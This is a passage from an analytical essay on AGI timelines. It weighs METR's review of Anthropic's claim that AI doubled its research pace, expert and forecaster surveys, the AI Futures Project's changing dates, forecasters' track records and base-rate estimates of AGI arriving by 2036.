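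METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

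### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning line at a figure of two, meaning two years of progress in one. The company has said that by then it will have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated version of this warning line.

The public version of that document described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed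 that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the line, a claim based partly on what it expects from its next models. A company that wants to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, but in August Anthropic also had a reason to make its progress look slow, because crossing the line brings expensive obligations. METR's outside estimate is therefore more useful than either of the company's statements, even with the redactions.

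### Twice as fast, or 1.4 times?

Other analyses of the benchmark scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Most are still near two, according to Rodriguez. The lower figures deserve attention, however, because two separate objections lead to an estimate of 1.4.

METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Unless the second explanation is right, the all-developer figure is more relevant to the 2036 test than Anthropic's own, because the test depends on how fast the best system anywhere improves.

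Toby Ord also reaches 1.4, by a different method that Rodriguez describes. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. A line fitted to the scores that allows for this jump is only 1.4 times as steep as before. METR's finding about compute doesn't fully answer this, because training compute may have grown at the same average rate as in earlier years while one large run in the middle of a short series still made the line steeper.

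The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores are just the part of the analysis that Anthropic left in, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to try to check the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

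This makes some acceleration likely but isn't enough to choose between 1.4 and 2, because readers without the redacted evidence can only decide how much to trust the people who have it. The two corrections may also partly overlap, so it would be wrong to multiply them and conclude that almost nothing happened.

Progress on AECI may also differ from progress on messier work, because the index consists of tasks with clear answers, and software can pass a test without being what people want. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Progress on such work could therefore be slower than progress on the index. It could also be faster, since METR points out that scores on mathematics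 tests have not started rising much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### From 12-fold productivity to a doubled pace

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae says that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

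Even if the poll answers are accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 20 days for the unchanged part and 6.7 days for the rest, so it goes 3.75 times faster. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could go at most five times faster. The exact answer to the poll therefore matters less than it seems to, because at six times instead of 12, the whole project would still go three times faster.

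Research is also only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods supply 45% of the growth in effective compute and larger computers supply the other 55%. If test scores follow effective compute, and the contribution from computers grows no faster than before, methods must improve (2 − 0.55)/0.45, or about 3.2, times as fast to double the overall pace. A 3.75-fold gain in research would be just enough to do that.

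That leaves out the need for experiments. If progress in methods depends equally on labour and experimental compute, as in the formula above, 3.75 times as much labour multiplies it by only the square root of 3.75, or about 1.9. The overall pace is then 0.55 + 0.45 × 1.9, or about 1.4 times the old one. So the polls can't help decide between METR's two estimates, because they fit the main one if chips hardly limit research and the lower one if chips limit it a good deal.

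Anthropic has also measured how much of its research Claude does from start to finish. According to Rodriguez, the share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. If that quarter took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go 1.33 times faster. For the work to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters. Anthropic told METR that most of the speedup does come from AI helping people, though interviewees also mentioned early signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own. One researcher described colleagues who "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

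Another estimate uses the volume of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' output. For example, if a researcher's output depends on code with an exponent of one-third and on everything else with an exponent of two-thirds, eight times as much code doubles output. If the exponent on code is one-fifth, output rises to only 1.5 times its previous level. The gain is smaller still if the extra code is less useful than the code people used to write by hand.

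### When trials check what developers believe

METR has good reason to distrust self-reports. In a trial it ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

By February 2026, METR had newer data suggesting that AI sped programmers up instead of slowing them down. Programmers from the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. The experiment had also become hard to run, because many programmers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the new figures likely understate the time AI saves.

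The trials provide little evidence about the size of the gain at Anthropic in October 2026. They used much weaker models in large existing projects, where a programmer's own knowledge helps a lot, and they measured the time to finish one task instead of a company's progress. They do show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a bigger mistake than confusing a sixfold gain with a twelvefold one.

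Anthropic's surveys have also had more ordinary faults. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it objected to the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had used the survey to argue that its AI could not yet automate research, so METR was criticising evidence for *less* AI progress. METR added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

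The case for an acceleration is stronger than the polls because it rests on the scores of Anthropic's models rather than on what employees believe about their own productivity. The later models score higher than the old trend predicted. METR uses self-reports only to try to explain the rise, so the 80% attributed to AI is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

### Would the speed-up last?

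A doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above one. In the model, a one-time increase in *R* speeds up software progress immediately, but ideas get harder to find as the software improves, so progress falls back towards its old rate unless *R* keeps rising faster than it used to.

The effect of a one-time boost can fade quickly. Suppose software had been improving threefold a year, and AI doubled that pace once but then helped no further. After a year, the pace would be only 1.2 times the old one if β were 1, and about 1.6 times if β were 0.3. Anthropic's acceleration has already lasted a year, and METR found signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, so a single boost that is now fading doesn't fit the evidence well.

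A series of boosts fits better, with *R* rising each time a new model takes over more of the work. The boosts could continue for several years even if *r* is below one, but they end once a company has automated all of the work. What happens next depends on *r*. Today's figures come from a time when people still make the most important contributions to training, so we can't use them to estimate *r*.

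METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, gives METR's reasons why the acceleration could be larger or smaller than a factor of two. Further automation could increase it, but Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

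If AECI keeps rising at about twice its old rate until October 2027, AI is adding enough to research to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it rises at four times the old rate, the feedback is getting stronger, and AGI before 2030 becomes much more plausible. If it drops back towards the old rate, either the late 2025 causes of the speedup have run out or experiments now limit progress.

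AI could affect the 2036 test without starting an explosion. At twice the old pace, the ten years to the end of 2036 would bring 20 years of progress, and at 1.4 times they would bring 14. A lasting gain would also partly offset a slowdown in chips. In the pessimistic case described earlier, effective compute narrowly fails to reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor by the end of 2036. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve after 2030, from a 1.4-fold gain each year to about twofold, effective compute would reach the anchor in the spring of 2036.

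## Reading the forecasts and checking the forecasters' record

Forecasters have seen most of the evidence described so far, yet their central dates for human-level AI still range from 2027 to the end of the century. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because the forecasts have different targets and conditions and were made at different times. A forecast from 2024, for example, doesn't reflect anything that happened in 2026.

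The longest-running large survey is by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. It questioned researchers in December 2024 but did not publish their answers until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, had about 1,900 people on its main AGI question in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's newest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). Karpathy and Erdil are among the few prominent sceptics who have committed to a date.

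| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 | Feasibility, not adoption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at desk work | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
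| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI that does all remote work | about 2045 | None |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that a company would hire as it hires an intern | about 2035 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A general AI that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI that passes a few set tests | August 2028 | None |
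| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, by a very demanding standard | 2028–2029 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Scott Alexander's definition of AGI, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, is the closest of these targets to the 2036 test, though none quite matches it. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 55% by the end of 2036. He allows for later dates because AI may need a form of memory that notes can't replace, or because progress in algorithms may depend on compute more than he expects.

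### How the wording moves the date

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. As Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions go to randomly chosen groups, so the two dates come largely from different people and could conflict even if few individuals contradicted themselves.

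The order of the questions may account for part of the gap. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, before respondents estimated a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for automating all jobs.

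A small change in the threshold can also double the forecast time. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years.

Researchers give different dates depending on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people how likely the milestone is within a given number of years, and asks others how many years it will take for the milestone to reach a given probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

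Combining the answers adds another difficulty. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a curve to each person's answers and then aggregating the curves. Suppose we take a simple average of the curves, and that 48% of respondents are sure AGI will arrive in 2035 while 52% are sure it will arrive in 2100. The average probability that AGI has arrived first passes 50% in 2100. If three people in every hundred switch from 2100 to 2035, it passes 50% in 2035. Real answers vary much more smoothly, but where the average curve is nearly flat, a slight change of opinion can still move the median by many years.

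Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Anyone who quotes only 2047 is using the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Both answers cover physical work, so neither is a good estimate for AGI as the 2036 test defines it.

Surveys are more useful for comparing one year with another, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost the same. Its central forecast for when machines will do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

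Other groups have moved the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of expert and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years, though it considers none of the forecasts especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users went from expecting AGI in about 50 years to expecting it in about five. They think the agreement between surveys, forecasting sites and compute models strengthens the case for earlier dates. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

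But these methods are less independent than they look. Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project both read METR's charts, and survey respondents read the same news as everyone else. If METR's tasks gave a misleading picture of progress, many of the forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

### One group's dates over a year

The AI Futures Project publishes new dates every few months with its reasons, so readers can see which evidence changed its forecasts. In December 2025, eight months after the *AI 2027* scenario appeared, the group released a new model and lengthened its timelines. It then shortened them in April, August and November 2026. The table gives the median dates it published up to August for the arrival of an automated coder, a coding AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than lose the AI.

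| Update | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the April change came mostly from METR's time horizons. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment that no measurement required, and it shortens his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

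By August the group wanted a method that depended less on the finish line. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduces one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

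The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. METR's trial of programmers gave an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate. If the uplift starts at 1.2, the date moves to about May 2029. If it starts at 2 but its excess over 1 doubles every ten months instead of every five, the date moves to early 2030. Kokotajlo based his five-month doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported that their uplift had gone from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply that the excess doubled about every two months.

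The group found it encouraging that this method, a third one based on company revenue and the older one based on time horizons gave similar dates. Their agreement is only modest evidence, since the same few people chose the uncertain inputs for all three. The August forecasts also covered a much wider range of dates than their medians suggest. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050, and Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would arrive after April 2030.

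In November the group changed its forecasts again, by much more than before. All its forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

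### What the November forecast depends on

The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
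| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of feedback | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The group treats it as the main ability that AI researchers still lack. The straight line assumes that the recent pace continues but doesn't increase, so the first date doesn't require a software intelligence explosion. Davidson's model assumes one and predicts superintelligence in about a year.

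Only the last method simulates how automation changes the pace of progress as it proceeds. The group runs its model many times, with different plausible values for uncertain inputs such as how fast ideas get harder to find. These runs normally give a wide range of dates. This time the group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and took their median date. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May makes the median date later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in the remaining runs than in most runs that meet the November condition alone.

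Filtering is a reasonable way to add new evidence to a model that is broadly right. But in August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. An outcome this unlikely under a model may mean that the model is faulty, and the few surviving runs may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues did a preliminary analysis to look for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. They say that they published quickly because the matter was urgent and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result.

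The six methods also share most of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's figures or its employees' opinions of their own productivity, and the filter uses METR's estimate, for which Anthropic redacted the most important support. Their agreement on 2027 and 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be unusual, or its staff overrate how much AI helps them, most of the dates will move later.

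The same caution applies to the other people who changed their minds in November. They were reacting to one report, so their agreement adds little to it. Thezvi covers several of them, including Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on Bio Anchors and now expects very rapid progress very soon. Thezvi thinks people who had paid attention to the AI companies should have shortened their timelines months earlier. In thezvi's account of the METR report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

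Thezvi still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam disagrees more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He thinks the gap he found between benchmarks and real work counts against the group's scenarios as well as METR's charts.

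A reader who gives the report no weight still has the August forecasts, whose medians for the superhuman researcher were about 2029 and 2030. METR's finding therefore matters far more to whether AGI arrives in 2027 than to whether it arrives by 2036. The long tail matters more for the 2036 test. Lifland's August forecast left a substantial chance that even coding would take decades to automate, and one company's fast year is weaker evidence against that possibility than against a median of 2030. The dates also assume that AI companies work at full speed, but they have already begun to pause some of their training.

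### Sixty years of early predictions

AI researchers have predicted human-level AI too early before. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the same year that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the field would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

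In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, which is convenient for a forecaster because the date is close enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. Experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier predictions that had already failed. One would expect this if most of the dates reflected habit and temperament.

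The record shows that expertise in building AI didn't make people good at predicting when AGI would arrive. It is weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because as long as AGI doesn't exist, every prediction whose date has passed has failed, whether AGI is two years away or two hundred.

Simon, Good and Minsky also had very little to extrapolate from. They had seen programs prove theorems and play a fair game of draughts, and nobody had a measure on which those programs were approaching human ability at a known rate. Forecasters now have several such measures. Their wait has also shrunk, while the old forecasts kept it about constant and let the date recede. (The latest AI Impacts survey does give 18 years, which is inside Armstrong and Sotala's range.)

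The chess forecast took about four times as long to come true as predicted. As a crude correction, multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by four gives eight to twelve years, or 2034 to 2038. One old prediction isn't enough to establish the right factor, but an error of ordinary size could push even a very short forecast past 2036.

### Underestimates since 2022

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for a tournament with 172 questions. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

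In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. The table combines some of his cases with one from the Forecasting Research Institute.

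| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
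| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress than most people on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but still greatly underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

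The most striking miss was in mathematics. The median respondent in the December 2024 survey thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year later the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd adds that mathematicians have not formally validated the proof and may need several years to do so, but that by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

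Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast trend continued. He also misread low scores. Benchmark scores usually follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will guess far too low.

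His results are persuasive about the direction of the error, but they cover a short and unusual period. The misses are also not independent. Anyone who expected progress to return to its old pace in 2025 would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons for the same reason, so dozens of failed forecasts may reflect a single mistake. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

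### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it predicts the state of AI month by month. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would delay the takeover of coding to early 2028. In August it raised the figure to 70–90%, which implies a date between late spring 2027 and the start of 2028.

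The 65% figure combines very different results, however. Second Thoughts pointed out that in the first grading, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak measures of how useful AI is. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

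The scenario ends in superintelligence because AI speeds up research, so the low grade for that speedup was a serious criticism. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two grades are for nearly the same quantity and were given less than a year apart. Either AI's contribution grew extraordinarily fast during 2026 or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, and outsiders can't tell which because the evidence is redacted.

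Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes the next five years year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges most of it correct up to early 2025. Two of the errors listed were events that came sooner than he predicted. In late 2022, the United States restricted chip exports to China, which he had expected in 2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he had expected in 2025. A third error was predicting a wave of AI propaganda that didn't appear. The judgement comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, and people remember the 2021 essay because it turned out well. Even so, it is a better record than most of his critics can show.

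### Does skill with benchmarks carry over to AGI?

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to know how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Forecasters' scores on questions about benchmarks measure only how well they predict the pace. Two people could predict METR's time horizon equally well for five years and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks a horizon of a work-year is enough and the other thinks AGI needs abilities that the horizon doesn't measure. When Kokotajlo reduced the required horizon from three years to one, he was judging the distance, and nothing in his record shows whether he does that well.

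Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. Nobody can have a record of dating AGI correctly before AGI exists, and even afterwards the forecasts may be difficult to score. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22% said that it already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, yet 52% thought it still needed a fundamental discovery. The sample is too small and informal to represent the field, but it shows that researchers can disagree about whether AGI already exists as well as when it will arrive.

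Errors about pace give some reason to distrust a late AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave even odds that an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Superforecasters chose 2028 and the public 2037. Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours when METR measured it in about March 2026, which leaves 1.4 doublings to reach eight hours. AI would get there by the autumn of 2026 at the recent pace, or by about the start of 2027 at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025. The experts' date looks several years too late on either trend.

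If the same people underestimate the pace when they think about AGI, their conditional median of 2050 is probably too late as well. The size of the correction is unclear because it depends on why each expert chose that date. An expert who puts AGI in 2050 because she thinks progress is slow should move her date much earlier, but a mathematics benchmark gives little reason to move it if she thinks present methods will never manage real professional work. A single median shows neither the differences between experts nor each expert's own uncertainty, and Murphy and colleagues found that each accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

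The early failures justify a correction in the opposite direction, because those forecasters underestimated how much work remained. Simon made this mistake even though he knew exactly what the programs of 1965 could do.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who choose to work on general intelligence tend to expect it sooner. A well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 had 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of them came from a conference on AGI, whose attendees were also the most likely to respond, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two broader AI conferences.

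AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to everyone it can reach who published at six leading venues, paying those who answer, and describing the topic only vaguely. In the 2024 round it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers (about 10%, down from 15% in 2023) and kept 1,580. A low response rate skews the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In 2023 Grace found that people whose first degree was from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and expected human-level machines sooner, so their underrepresentation probably made the forecast dates slightly too late.

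The larger bias is probably the underrepresentation of staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at those venues, as Portfolio notes. They know about unreleased models that academics can't see, though people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join companies trying to build it. The typical respondent is an expert in machine learning, not in forecasting. In the 2023 round, only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace herself advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

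Company leaders have the best information and the strongest reason to sound optimistic, because a near date for AGI attracts investors and staff. Todd suggests adjusting for this by assuming that what they promise in six months will take six to 18 months, which would have worked well recently. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast by the same factor of one to three gives two to nine years, from October 2028 to October 2035, just inside the limit for the 2036 test. However, the adjustment is based on promises about the next few months and may be too small for a promise about AGI.

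Hassabis cut his forecast by more than half within ten months. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, has been much steadier. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. It hasn't arrived yet, but he now gives better than even odds that "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, will arrive before then. Commercial interest doesn't explain his date well, because he first gave it when he had much less to sell and language models could barely write a sentence.

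Campaigners have interests too. Lifland and colleagues use their November forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, and a date in 2027 makes that call more urgent. In their favour, they lengthened their timelines in December 2025, even though later dates made their best-known work look premature. Academics who do not research large language models may find late dates more comfortable, and superforecasters lose less if they are too cautious along with everyone else than if they are wrong alone.

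## Combining the evidence into a probability

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened. Nobody has built AGI, so a simple count gives a probability of zero, which is plainly too confident.

### What 70 years without AGI imply

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a related problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and begins by treating every possible chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *S* successes in *N* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

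(*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2)

If AI research began in 1956 and each year is a trial, there have been 70 trials and no successes by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/72. If it doesn't arrive that year, the chance for the year after is 1/73. The chance that it doesn't arrive in any of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, which leaves a chance of about 12% that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

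The answer depends on how finely one divides the time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One counts a single ten-year trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next ten years, while the other counts ten one-year trials and gets 48%. To remove the inconsistency, they use a continuous version of the rule. If an amount *T* has gone by without a success, the chance of at least one success in a further amount *t* is

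*t*/(*T* + *t*)

For AGI this gives 10/80, or 12.5%. But *T* and *t* could measure research effort instead of years. If the next decade has three times as much research as all the years so far, the chance is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%.

| What counts as a trial | Next ten years, compared with everything so far | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | One-seventh as much | 12.5% |
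| A year since 2000 | 38% as much | 28% |
| A fixed amount of research | 3 times as much | 75% |
| A 1% increase in total research, if it has grown steadily | One-seventh as much | 12.5% |
| A fixed amount of training compute, growing fivefold a year | 10 million times as much | Almost 100% |

Much of the disagreement about directed design comes from this choice of unit. Someone who counts years assumes that a year in the 1960s, with few researchers and very weak computers, was as likely to produce AGI as a year in the 2030s. If we count research instead, we assume that doubling the work doubles the chance, which is roughly what people mean when they say that engineers can get there quickly by trying hard. Laplace's rule can't show which assumption is right.

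However, past failures count against the 75% estimate. Total research quadruples in ten years if it grows by 15% a year. If it had always grown at that pace, the same method would have given a 75% chance of AGI in each of the three decades since 1996, and only a one in 64 chance of three failures in a row. Counting years since 1956 instead gives a 57% chance of those three failures. A person who considered the two units equally plausible in 1996 should now give the research unit less than 3% of the weight, for a combined estimate of about 14%.

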